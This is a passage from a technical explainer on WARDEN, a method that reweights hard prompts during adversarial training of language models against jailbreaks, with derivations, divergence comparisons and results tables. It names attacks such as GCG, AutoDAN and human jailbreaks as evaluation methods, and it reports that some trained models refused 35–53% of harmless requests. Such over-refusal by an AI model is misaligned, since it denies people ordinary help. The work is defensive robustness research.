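| Temperature τ | Weights on losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2.8 (%) | Weighted loss | KL divergence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 21, 22, 23, 35 | 1.24 | 0.03 |
| 2.60 | 17, 18, 20, 46 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6, 7, 9, 78 | 2.29 | 0.63 |
| Near zero | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 2.80 | 1.39 |

The pattern at the two ends of the table holds for any set of losses. When τ is very large, exp(ℓ_i/τ) is close to 1 + ℓ_i/τ, so M is close to one plus the mean loss divided by τ, and τ log M approaches the mean. When τ is close to zero, the largest exponential dominates the sum. M lies between exp(ℓ_max/τ)/n and exp(ℓ_max/τ), so τ log M lies between ℓ_max − τ log n and ℓ_max. If n is fixed, τ log M therefore approaches ℓ_max as τ shrinks to zero.

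The gradient of the aggregate with respect to the parameters is the sum of the prompts' own gradients, weighted by w_i*. At r = 0.1, the fourth prompt's gradient has a weight of 46% instead of 25%. A small change in the parameters also shifts the best weights and the best λ, but both are already at an optimum, so these shifts don't affect the loss to first order.

For CAT, ignoring the cut-offs, exp(ℓ_i/τ) is the ratio of the harmful answer's probability to the refusal's, raised to the power 1/τ. Suppose the probability ratio is 0.25 on one prompt and 30 on another. The second prompt then gets 120 times the weight of the first at τ = 1, and about six times at τ = 2.60. When losses are this spread out, a seemingly moderate temperature can leave the easier prompts with almost no influence.

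### What the soft penalty changes

When λ takes its best value, κ usually has no effect on the weights. Suppose κ is 0.1 in the example instead of zero. The radius still binds at a temperature of 2.60, so λ falls from 2.60 to 2.50 and the weights do not change. The aggregate falls by κr = 0.01, a constant that does not affect the gradient.

The penalty keeps the temperature from falling below κ, which matters when the losses are nearly equal. Without it, the temperature that exactly meets the radius constraint shrinks toward zero along with the differences between the losses, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. For κ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this floor takes effect once the standard deviation of the losses drops below roughly 0.045. Zhang and colleagues say κ is there for numerical stability, and the algebra supports this for the variant that solves for λ exactly. If training adjusts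 λ slowly instead, the temperature may not match the radius, and κ is simply added to the current λ.

### A penalty on uneven losses

For a small radius, the worst-case loss has a simple approximation. Expanding τ log M for large τ gives the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2τ. With κ negligible, the aggregate is then approximately

$$\min_{\tau}\Big\{\bar\ell+\tau r+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\tau}\Big\}=\bar\ell+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

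where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The best temperature in this approximation is the standard deviation divided by √(2r).

In the example, the variance is 1.1. With r = 0.1, the approximation gives 1 + √0.22, or about 1.47, while the exact value is 1.50. With r = 0.5, it gives 2.05, while the exact value is 2.15. Kuhn and colleagues show that expansions of this type hold for most smooth divergences when the radius is small, with a constant that depends on the divergence.

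Read this way, WARDEN's loss is the average plus a penalty that grows with the spread of the losses and is zero when every prompt has the same loss. The two invented models in the earlier example of 100 prompts both have an average loss of 1, but the penalty separates them. Model A has a loss of 1 on every prompt, so its worst-case loss is 1 at any radius. Model B has 95 losses of 0 and five of 20, and its worst-case loss is about 3.5 at r = 0.1. The variance approximation gives only 2.9 for model B because it omits the higher terms of the expansion, which matter when a few losses are extreme. Putting half the weight on the hardest five prompts, as the earlier table did, would take a radius of about 0.83.

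A plain variance penalty would also count unusually good results against the model. Reflecting the four losses around their mean gives 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and −0.8 (CAT's loss can be negative). The mean and variance are unchanged, so the approximation is still 1.47. But the outlier is now a prompt on which the model does well, and the exact worst-case loss at r = 0.1 is 1.42, compared with 1.50 for the original four. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the general point that the worst-case form penalises only the risk of high losses.

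At larger radii, the mean plus the variance penalty can fall when the model gets worse. With the reflected losses and r = 0.5, slightly raising the loss on the easiest prompt would lower this total, because the smaller spread would cut the penalty by more than the mean rose. Under the exact formula, raising any single loss always raises the aggregate, because the exponential weights are always positive.

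Statisticians also have reason to prefer the worst-case form because it stays convex in the parameters whenever the individual losses are. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) observes that the variance of the loss is generally not convex even then, so minimising it directly can run into local minima. Language models don't gain this advantage, because their individual losses are not convex in the parameters. WARDEN's loss is still convex in λ, however, which makes that single number easy to find.

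### Other ways to favour the hard prompts

KL divergence is one choice among many. The same four losses show how the main alternatives differ:

| Aggregate | Weights on losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2.8 (%) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.2 | 16, 19, 21, 44 | 1.47 |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 17, 18, 20, 46 | 1.50 |
| Tilted loss, τ = 1 | 6, 7, 9, 78 | 1.66 |
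| CVaR, worst half | 0, 0, 50, 50 | 1.70 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 2.80 |

Most of these come from a single formula. An f-divergence measures the distance from equal weights as

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(n\,w_i),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The quantity n·w_i is a prompt's weight relative to its equal share, so f sets the cost of giving a prompt double weight, half weight and so on. KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t.

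The Lagrangian step works as before. A second multiplier, ρ, then enforces the requirement that the weights sum to one, and each prompt's weight can be chosen separately. The result, which Zhang and colleagues state for general f before turning to KL, is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\ \rho}\ \Big\{\lambda r+\rho+\tau\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f^{*}\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\rho}{\tau}\Big)\Big\},\qquad f^{*}(y)=\max_{t}\{t\,y-f(t)\}.$$

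The function f* is the convex conjugate of f. Where it is smooth, its slope at (ℓ_i − ρ)/τ gives prompt i's weight relative to an equal share. For KL divergence, f*(y) is e^(y−1). The best ρ is τ log M − τ, and substituting it recovers the formula with one unknown.

The slope of f* is convenient for comparing the methods because it shows how quickly a prompt's weight rises with its loss. For KL, the weight rises exponentially. For the chi-square divergence, where f(t) = (t − 1)², the weight is zero below a threshold loss and rises linearly above it.

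Because of that straight line, the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball is exactly the mean plus the square root of the product of the radius and the variance, as long as no weight reaches zero. The 1.47 that was an approximation for a KL radius of 0.1 is exact for a chi-square radius of 0.2. Radii for different divergences are not on the same scale, so a chi-square radius of 0.1 would give only 1.33.

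Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses. In the example, CVaR for the worst half is the average of 0.6 and 2.8, which is 1.7. CVaR fits the general formula if f is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond, which limits each prompt's weight to 1/α times its equal share. The weight is then a step function of the loss. Prompts below the threshold drop out of training, and all those above it get the same weight, so the prompts with losses of 0.6 and 2.8 count equally.

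KL weights have no such cap. A KL radius of log 2, about 0.69, is the smallest that is sure to contain every set of weights that CVaR allows for the worst half. At that radius, the worst-case loss in the example is 2.35, compared with 1.7 for CVaR, because the adversary can put 81% of the weight on the hardest prompt. If the prompt with a loss of 2.8 were a mislabelled harmless request, CVaR for the worst half would limit its weight to twice an equal share, but the KL ball would not.

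A ball defined by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, behaves more like the maximum. The adversary takes weight from the easiest prompts and gives it all to the hardest. With a radius of 0.1, it moves ten percentage points of weight from the loss of 0.2 to the loss of 2.8, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.26. Kuhn and colleagues note that such a ball produces a mixture of CVaR and the maximum.

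#### Fixing the temperature instead of the radius

The closest relative of WARDEN's loss appears in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020). It replaces the average with

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{t\,\ell_i}\Big).$$

With t = 1/τ, this is τ log M, the second term of WARDEN's formula. The developer chooses the tilt t in advance, and there is no radius. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes this quantity as a worst-case reweighting with a KL penalty, so the table's value of 1.66 for τ = 1 is the weighted loss of 2.29 minus a KL penalty of 0.63. The paper also identifies the quantity with the entropic risk measure of mathematical finance. According to *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), a longer treatment of the method, statisticians and information theorists had studied variants of the loss extensively,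 but few people used it in machine learning.

Li and colleagues prove that, for the model that minimises the tilted loss, increasing a positive tilt never raises the maximum loss or the variance of the losses, and never lowers the average loss. WARDEN makes the same trade-off. The proof covers generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, and assumes that training finds the true minimum. For deep networks, Li and colleagues rely on experiments. They also relate their loss to "superquantile" methods, usually another name for CVaR, but they analyse the k-th smallest loss, which is a quantile rather than the average of a tail.

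Fixing the radius and fixing the temperature can produce the same weights on any one set of losses, but the weights differ once the losses change size. If all four losses double, a fixed KL radius of 0.1 doubles the temperature to 5.2 and the weights don't change. With τ fixed at 1, the weight on the hardest prompt rises from 78% to 97%. If the losses halve instead, it falls to 52%. Losses shrink during training, so a fixed temperature tends to bring the objective back toward the ordinary average as the model improves, even though the model may still fail on the hard prompts. A fixed radius keeps the emphasis constant relative to the spread of the losses, down to the floor set by κ, so it still favours the hardest prompt when all the losses are low and the differences between them may be noise.

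Li and colleagues also use a negative tilt, which gives hard samples less weight than easy ones, for data with corrupted labels. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same reversal more generally. Replacing the worst distribution in an ambiguity set with the best one recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics, a field concerned with keeping outliers from distorting a result. "Robust" therefore has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. A robust statistician would discount the loss of 2.8 as a possible error, while a distributionally robust optimiser gives it the most weight.

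### Ordinary adversarial training moves the samples

Ordinary adversarial training, as noted earlier, is itself a DRO problem, whose ambiguity set comes from moving samples instead of reweighting them. The limit on movement uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures how far the earth must travel to form another pile. A number p determines how the individual journeys combine. At p = ∞ only the longest journey counts, so a ball of radius ε contains exactly the distributions that can be formed by moving every piece of the data by at most ε. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that ordinary adversarial training matches this case:

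$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i)\ =\ \max_{Q:\ W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,x)].$$

For a finite p, the right-hand side is at least as large, because the samples share one budget. With four samples and p = 2, the adversary could leave three unchanged and move the fourth by 2ε. It can therefore concentrate on the samples where movement raises the loss most. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* applies this idea in an attack that uses none of the budget on images the model already misclassifies, which leaves more for the others.

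In Staib and Jegelka's test on handwritten digits, training against a stronger adversary didn't produce a stronger model. Ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack did best when the attacker at test time had a separate budget for each image. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the true worst case, or that training may have made the model more robust to attacks with a shared budget but raised its losses under ordinary attacks.

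The dual of the transport problem has a similar form to the KL one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius R as

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\ \Big\{\gamma R+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{z}\,\big[L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,x_i)\big]\Big\},$$

where c(z, x_i) is the cost of moving sample x_i to z. In both formulas, a price multiplies the radius and a second term replaces the average loss. Here the replacement happens inside each sample, and the results are then averaged as usual. In the KL formula, each sample's loss stays as it is and the averaging changes.

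Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty γ instead of the radius. If the network is smooth and the penalty is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak that gradient ascent can find, and they obtain guarantees for small perturbations. With the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also point out that a KL or chi-square ball contains only distributions over the samples already in the data, whereas a Wasserstein ball includes distributions over inputs that nobody collected. Reweighting the training prompts therefore can't introduce an attack that is missing from them.

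*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to TRADES and MART, two widely used training methods for image classifiers that compare a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. It defines a transport cost equal to the usual distance up to ε and infinite beyond it. No sample can then move further than ε, and the optimal multiplier on this cost is zero, which leaves the ordinary inner search. The paper also proposes a softer version that adjusts the multiplier during training, lowering it when the perturbed images are less than the allowed distance from the originals. WARDEN learns λ by the same logic, using weights in place of distances.

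Running the two operations one after the other loses nothing in principle. Weights are never negative, so the most damaging perturbation of a prompt is the same whatever its weight:

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \sum_i w_i\,L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i)=\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\ \max_{\delta_i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i).$$

The KL limit and penalty depend only on the weights and don't affect this argument. WARDEN can therefore run the base method's full attack first and compute the weights afterwards. ARMOR, the earlier method from Birrell and Ebrahimi, instead uses one shared budget for moving and reweighting.

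The equation assumes that the attack maximises the same loss that the weights multiply. The base methods only partly meet this condition, for the reasons given in the previous section, so WARDEN can assign the worst-case weights to perturbations that are not the worst case.

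## How is the loss computed at each training step?

WARDEN applies the log-sum-exp formula to one batch at a time. At each training step, it computes the current model's loss on each harmful prompt in the batch and uses only those losses to set the prompts' weights.

### One training step

Zhang and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests, each with its refusal and its harmful target answer. If the base method uses ordinary conversations, draw a batch of those too.
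2. Run the base method's attack on each harmful request, with its usual budget and number of steps.
3. Compute the per-sample adversarial loss of each perturbed prompt with the base method's own formula.
4. Update λ using these losses.
5. Combine the losses with the new λ into λr + τ log M, where M is the mean of exp(ℓ_i/τ) over the batch and τ = λ + κ.
6. Add the utility loss, if there is one, as a plain average.
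7. Update the model's parameters with the base method's optimiser.

Only the fourth and fifth steps are new. The last step uses the ordinary gradient, except that it weights each prompt by w_i, which is proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), instead of by 1/n.

A programmer can get the same result by computing the weights first and then minimising the weighted sum of the losses. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, solving the same one-number problem at each step to weight spans of text. This method gives the same result only if the software holds the weights constant while differentiating. Otherwise each prompt's share is multiplied by 1 + (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/τ, where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. In the running example of four losses (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8), with r = 0.1, that would raise the hardest prompt's share from 46%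 to 68%. At τ = 1 the easiest prompt's share would become negative, and training would make the model worse on it.

WARDEN's weights always sum to one, but it can still strengthen adversarial training overall. Suppose a CAT batch has eight harmful prompts, and seven are already below the cut-offs, where the gradient is almost zero. Averaging weights the remaining prompt's gradient by 12.5%, while WARDEN with r = 0.1 weights it by up to 29%. The push toward refusal can therefore more than double while the utility loss keeps the same weight. Raising the weight on CAT's adversarial loss might produce some of the same effect as adding WARDEN.

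### Three ways to set λ

The treatments of λ differ in how they use the derivative of the batch loss with respect to λ. This derivative equals r − KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution with weights w_i and P has equal weights. (Differentiating λr + τ log M gives r + log M − Σ w_i ℓ_i/τ, and the last two terms are −KL(Q‖P) because log(n w_i) = ℓ_i/τ − log M.) If KL(Q‖P) exceeds r, the derivative is negative and minimising the loss means raising λ, whereas if KL(Q‖P) is below r, λ should fall.

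The simplest method keeps λ fixed at a chosen value. The radius r then has no effect on training, because λr is a constant. Zhang and colleagues use this version only for comparison.

**Learned (WARDEN-L).** Here λ takes one gradient step per batch and then returns to a permitted range if it has left it:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Pi_{[\lambda_{\min},\lambda_{\max}]}\Big(\lambda-\eta_\lambda\big(r-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big)\Big).$$

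For their main results, Zhang and colleagues start λ at 5 and use a learning rate η_λ between 0.00001 and 0.001. These rates are too low for λ to fall far. Since the KL divergence is never negative, a plain gradient step can lower λ by at most η_λ r. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, with a rate of 0.001 and a radius of 0.1, λ could fall by less than 0.04 over the 360 steps that Xhonneux and colleagues list for CAPO, or rise by up to about 1.5. With an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, λ could change by roughly 0.4 in either direction. The lower rates used with CAT keep λ between about 4.9 and 5.2 over 780 steps.

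WARDEN-L is therefore close to a tilted loss with a fixed temperature, so it is puzzling that Zhang and colleagues found clearly different attack success rates for learned and fixed λ with the same initial value.

**WARDEN-O** solves for the best λ exactly on each batch, using the fact that the derivative never decreases as λ grows. The solver first checks the derivative at λ = 0. If it is zero or positive, the weights stay within the radius even at the lowest permitted temperature, so the solver returns λ = 0. If it is negative, the solver tries larger values of λ until the derivative turns positive. The best λ then lies between zero and that value, and the solver narrows the range by bisection, repeatedly checking the midpoint and keeping the half where the sign changes.

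For the four example losses, with r = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, a search that doubles λ from 1 goes as follows:

| λ tried | Temperature τ | KL divergence | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.39 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.54 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.07 | +0.03 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.10 | about 0 |

The search stops at the temperature where the weights just meet the KL limit.

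The solver first checks λ = 0, where the temperature equals κ. The formula divides by the temperature, so κ must be positive. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studies the same objective and includes the same small penalty, because it keeps the objective smooth enough for the paper's convergence proofs.

A positive κ doesn't by itself prevent numerical overflow. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, point out that at a temperature of 0.01, a value of only 0.89 makes the exponential too large for a single-precision number. WARDEN-O meets a similar problem at each step, since its first check uses the lowest temperature. With κ = 0.1, a CAPO loss of 64 would require computing e⁶⁴⁰. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest loss before taking exponentials and add it back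 afterwards:

$$\tau\log M=\ell_{\max}+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{(\ell_i-\ell_{\max})/\tau}\Big).$$

No exponent is then above zero.

### How the base loss shapes the weights

The same temperature λ can weight prompts very differently depending on the base method. With CAT, if two prompts have losses of −1.4 and 3.4, λ = 5 gives the second 2.6 times the weight of the first. CAPO squares the distance from its target margin, which spreads the losses much further. With a target of 2, margins of −2 and −6 give losses of 16 and 64, and the same λ gives the second prompt about 15,000 times the weight of the first. So WARDEN-L, which starts at λ = 5 with both methods, can begin close to the average of the prompt losses with CAT and close to their maximum with CAPO. WARDEN-O avoids this because its temperature adjusts to the spread of the losses.

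Making the CAPO loss one-sided, so that it is zero above the target margin, would stop WARDEN from giving extra weight to prompts that the model already refuses more firmly than required. It would also remove CAPO's pressure against excessive refusal.

With the usual settings, CAT's cut-offs keep a prompt's loss from falling much below −4.5, so the prompts that the model handles well have losses near that value and get similar weights. This floor helps WARDEN-O. Removing all the weight from one prompt in a batch of eight requires a KL divergence of log(8/7), or about 0.13, which is more than a radius of 0.1 allows. Without the floor, one prompt with an extremely low loss could therefore use up nearly the whole radius and leave the other seven with almost equal weights, however much their losses differed.

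If the code clamps low values, the cut-offs don't limit how high a hard prompt's loss can go. If it instead follows the reversed formula in Xhonneux and colleagues' main text, every prompt on which the model fails badly has a loss close to −4.5, so WARDEN could barely distinguish between those prompts.

If the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, a long harmful answer tends to lower a prompt's CAT loss but can raise its CAPO loss, because CAPO measures change from the original model and small changes per token add up. Suppose the attack raises the harmful answer's log-probability by 0.2 per token and leaves the refusal's unchanged. A 10-token answer then has a margin of −2 and a loss of 16, while a 40-token answer has a margin of −8 and a loss of 100. The model is equally vulnerable per token in both cases, but WARDEN treats the longer answer as much harder. Averaging over tokens would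 remove most of this effect.

### A batch in place of the dataset

Zhang and colleagues' derivation places the ambiguity set around the whole training set, but their algorithm places it around the current batch, as Birrell and Ebrahimi's earlier method for images does. Whether a prompt counts as hard therefore depends on which other prompts are in the same batch.

Small batches move some of the extra weight from the hardest prompts to moderately hard ones. With r = 0.1 and all four example prompts in one batch, the prompt with a loss of 2.8 gets 46% of the weight and the one with a loss of 0.6 gets 20%. If training instead uses batches of two, with all six possible pairs equally common, the harder prompt in each pair gets 72%. Averaged over the pairs, the hardest prompt's share falls to 36%, while the share of the prompt with a loss of 0.6 rises to 29% because it is the harder prompt in two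 of its three pairs.

The batch loss also underestimates the full-dataset worst-case loss on average. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any objective that combines a divergence ball with a divergence penalty, which includes WARDEN's. The dual formula for the full dataset chooses its multipliers once, to minimise an average over all the data, whereas batch training chooses them again for each batch and then averages the results. Because each batch is minimised separately, the average of these minima can't be higher than the full-dataset minimum, and it is usually lower.

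The size of the gap depends on the objective. In the bounds below, which leave out constant factors, n is the batch size and b is the range of possible losses:

| Objective | Largest possible bias, roughly |
|---|---|
| CVaR, worst fraction α | b/√(αn) |
| Chi-square ball of radius r | b√((1 + r) log n / n) |
| Chi-square penalty κ, no ball | b²/(κn) |
| Any divergence ball with a divergence penalty | G/n |

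The last bound covers WARDEN only if the losses, sorted from lowest to highest, rise with rank at a rate of at most G, so that there are no sudden jumps. A model that handles 95% of prompts well and fails badly on the rest violates this condition, even though reweighting is supposed to help in that situation.

Model B from the earlier example has a loss of 20 on 5% of prompts and zero on the others. With r = 0.1, its worst-case loss is about 3.5 over the whole dataset, but it averages 3.3 over random batches of 64 and only 2.2 over batches of eight. About two-thirds of the batches of eight contain no hard prompt, so WARDEN's reweighting has no effect on them. The bias should therefore matter more for CAT, which has about eight harmful prompts per batch, than for CAPO, which has 64. For the same reason, a radius tuned at one batch size may not suit another.

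Small batches worked better in Levy and colleagues' experiments than their bounds suggest. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained image networks, using CVaR and the two chi-square objectives. Almost every batch size above 10 led to a solution close to the best one, except with the chi-square ball on handwritten and typed digits. The batch estimates were biased about as much as the theory predicts, but the models that minimised the biased objective were closer to the true minimisers than expected. The bias bounds don't require convex losses, so they also apply to language models. The experimental results may not, since none of the tests involved a KL ball, a neural network with all its layers trained, or adversarial prompts.

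### Estimators that reduce the bias

Levy and colleagues also tried to remove most of the bias with a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator. It computes the gradient on a small batch, then adds a correction from a larger batch of random size. The correction is based on the difference between the larger batch's gradient and the average of its two halves' gradients. On average, this reproduces the gradient of a very large batch with much less computation. But the individual estimates vary so much that training was slower in practice. In a comparison on two datasets, the method with a starting batch of ten never came within 2% of the best training loss, while ordinary batches of 50 did so on both.

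The bias at a given temperature arises because WARDEN computes M, the mean exponential, from one batch. Qi and colleagues instead carry an estimate of M from step to step, so that each prompt is compared with the wider dataset. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) had done this only for a KL penalty and left the hard limit as an open problem. The later method handles both the penalty and the limit, and its convergence guarantee needs only a constant batch size. The proofs assume bounded losses, which CAT satisfies only with further restrictions because its away term has no lower bound. The fastest versions also need gradients at two sets of parameters in each step, though Qi and colleagues offer simpler versions for deep learning.

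Gladin and colleagues change the divergence instead. Their "Safe KL" gives prompt i a weight, relative to an equal share, of

$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{1+s\,e^{u_i}},\qquad u_i=\frac{\ell_i-a}{\tau},$$

where a is a single number learned during training and s is a small positive constant. When s is close to zero, this is nearly the KL weight. The weight depends only on the prompt's own loss and on a, so the gradient is an unbiased estimate for a slightly altered objective, whatever the batch size. It also can't exceed 1/s, which would limit the influence of a mislabelled prompt.

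When they used a linear model to predict California house prices, Safe KL usually reached a lower loss than Levy and colleagues' batch method with batches of 10 or 100, and did about as well with batches of 1,000. The constant s needs tuning because a large value distorts the objective and a very small one slows training. The method also keeps the temperature fixed, so WARDEN would still need a way to set λ. Zhang and colleagues use none of these estimators.

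### Whole batches or smaller pieces

Batches of 64 often don't fit in a GPU's memory, so training code processes a batch in smaller pieces and adds up the gradients. Splitting the batch doesn't change the result for an ordinary average, but it does for WARDEN, because the weights depend on which losses the code compares. A piece of eight CAT examples contains about one harmful prompt. If the code computed weights within that piece, the prompt would always have a weight of 1, and WARDEN would train the model exactly as CAT does.

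The pseudocode computes one set of weights from all the losses in the batch, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how the software divides batches or link to any WARDEN code. WARDEN builds on Xhonneux's public *Continuous-AdvTrain* code, which contains the training scripts for CAT and CAPO. In at least one run, WARDEN-O on Mistral-7B, the code must have compared several prompts at a time, because the plotted values of the solved λ fall rapidly as training proceeds. If each piece of a batch had contained only one harmful prompt, the KL divergence would always have been zero and the solver would have returned λ = 0 from the start.

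Code that processes a batch in pieces can still compute the correct weights if it first runs the model on every perturbed prompt to collect the losses. It then sets the weights from those losses and runs the pieces again to compute gradients. The extra run adds about 5% to the passes through the model in a CAT step and about 8% in a CAPO step, by Xhonneux and colleagues' method of counting.

If the whole batch fits in memory, the extra computation is close to nothing. Each bisection check takes at most 64 exponentials and some additions, and a few dozen checks are enough. The attack, by contrast, runs a model with billions of parameters forward and backward ten times for every harmful prompt. Zhang and colleagues say WARDEN uses a comparable amount of computation to the base methods, but they don't report separate timings.

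## How much robustness was gained, and how much usefulness was lost?

Zhang and colleagues trained four language models using CAT, CAPO or MixAT, both with and without WARDEN. Adding WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the other two, the base method had already brought the rate to zero. The largest reduction was from 44.1% to 20.6%. But three of the 16 models trained with WARDEN refused between 35% and 53% of a set of harmless requests, far more than the same models trained without it.

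### The experiment

The four models are Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They came out in 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 8 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the models in wide use at the end of 2026.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on the same 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. They used four kinds of attack:

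- Direct requests, which put the harmful request to the model in plain words.
- Human jailbreaks, which wrap the request in a text that someone wrote to get past refusals.
- AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts.
- GCG, the suffix search described earlier.

The average attack success rate is the unweighted mean of the four rates. The test uses only 40 requests because attacks are slow. Dékány and colleagues estimate that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days per model on one A100, so 40 requests would take about a day, which is longer than it takes to train the model.

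Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with three multiple-choice tests and a set of 40 harmless queries. The tests were MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain school science questions.

In the table below, "released" means a model that others had published, and "retrained" means one that Zhang and colleagues trained with the public code. "Knowledge" is the average score on MMLU and the two ARC tests. All figures are percentages.

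| Model and method | Direct | Human | AutoDAN | GCG | Average ASR | Knowledge | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B**, untreated | 82.5 | 87.5 | 95 | 77.5 | 85.63 | 73.2 | 100 |
| CAT, released | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 15 | 5.00 | 72.0 | 97.5 |
| CAT, retrained | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 7.50 | 71.8 | 90 |
| CAT + WARDEN-L | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 3.88 | 71.6 | 100 |
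| CAT + WARDEN-O | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 6.13 | 71.3 | 97.5 |
| CAPO, retrained | 25 | 13 | 30 | 22.5 | 22.63 | 72.9 | 97.5 |
| CAPO + WARDEN-L | 20 | 24 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 19.75 | 70.0 | 55 |
| CAPO + WARDEN-O | 17.5 | 8.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.13 | 70.8 | 47.5 |
| MixAT, released | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 72.9 | 97.5 |
| MixAT + WARDEN-L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| **Mistral-7B**, untreated | 80 | 77.5 | 95 | 87.5 | 85.00 | 68.1 | 100 |
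| CAT, retrained | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 10.00 | 67.7 | 100 |
| CAT + WARDEN-L | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 5.63 | 67.2 | 95 |
| CAT + WARDEN-O | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.75 | 67.3 | 95 |
| CAPO, retrained | 67.5 | 29 | 25 | 55 | 44.13 | 65.9 | 97.5 |
| CAPO + WARDEN-L | 55 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 38.63 | 67.1 | 95 |
| CAPO + WARDEN-O | 32.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 27.5 | 20.63 | 67.1 | 95 |
| **Llama-2-7B**, untreated | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 32.5 | 11.25 | 58.0 | 100 |
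| CAT, released | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 11.25 | 57.0 | 92.5 |
| CAT, retrained | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 32.5 | 10.63 | 56.8 | 97.5 |
| CAT + WARDEN-L | 0 | 1 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 7.75 | 57.3 | 97.5 |
| CAT + WARDEN-O | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 20 | 6.50 | 56.7 | 97.5 |
| CAPO, retrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58.2 | 85 |
| CAPO + WARDEN-L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 57.1 | 97.5 |
| CAPO + WARDEN-O | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 57.1 | 97.5 |
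| **Llama-3-8B**, untreated | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 10 | 5.00 | 79.1 | 100 |
| CAT, released | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 77.7 | 85 |
| CAT, retrained | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 6.25 | 78.2 | 100 |
| CAT + WARDEN-L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.0 | 65 |
| CAT + WARDEN-O | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 4.50 | 78.1 | 100 |
| MixAT, released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 3.13 | 77.6 | 90 |
| MixAT + WARDEN-L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 77.6 | 100 |

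The averages here are calculated from the separate columns. For Zephyr, Zhang and colleagues print an attack average of 6.25 for CAT with WARDEN-O, where the columns give 6.13, and an average utility of 79.8 for CAPO, where the four scores give 79.08.

### Gains and losses

CAPO gained the most robustness. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN-O more than halved the average attack success rate, and the model answered only one fewer harmless query than before. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN-O cut the average rate from 22.6% to 12.1%. WARDEN-L lowered both averages by much less, and the success rate of human jailbreaks on Zephyr rose from 13% to 24%.

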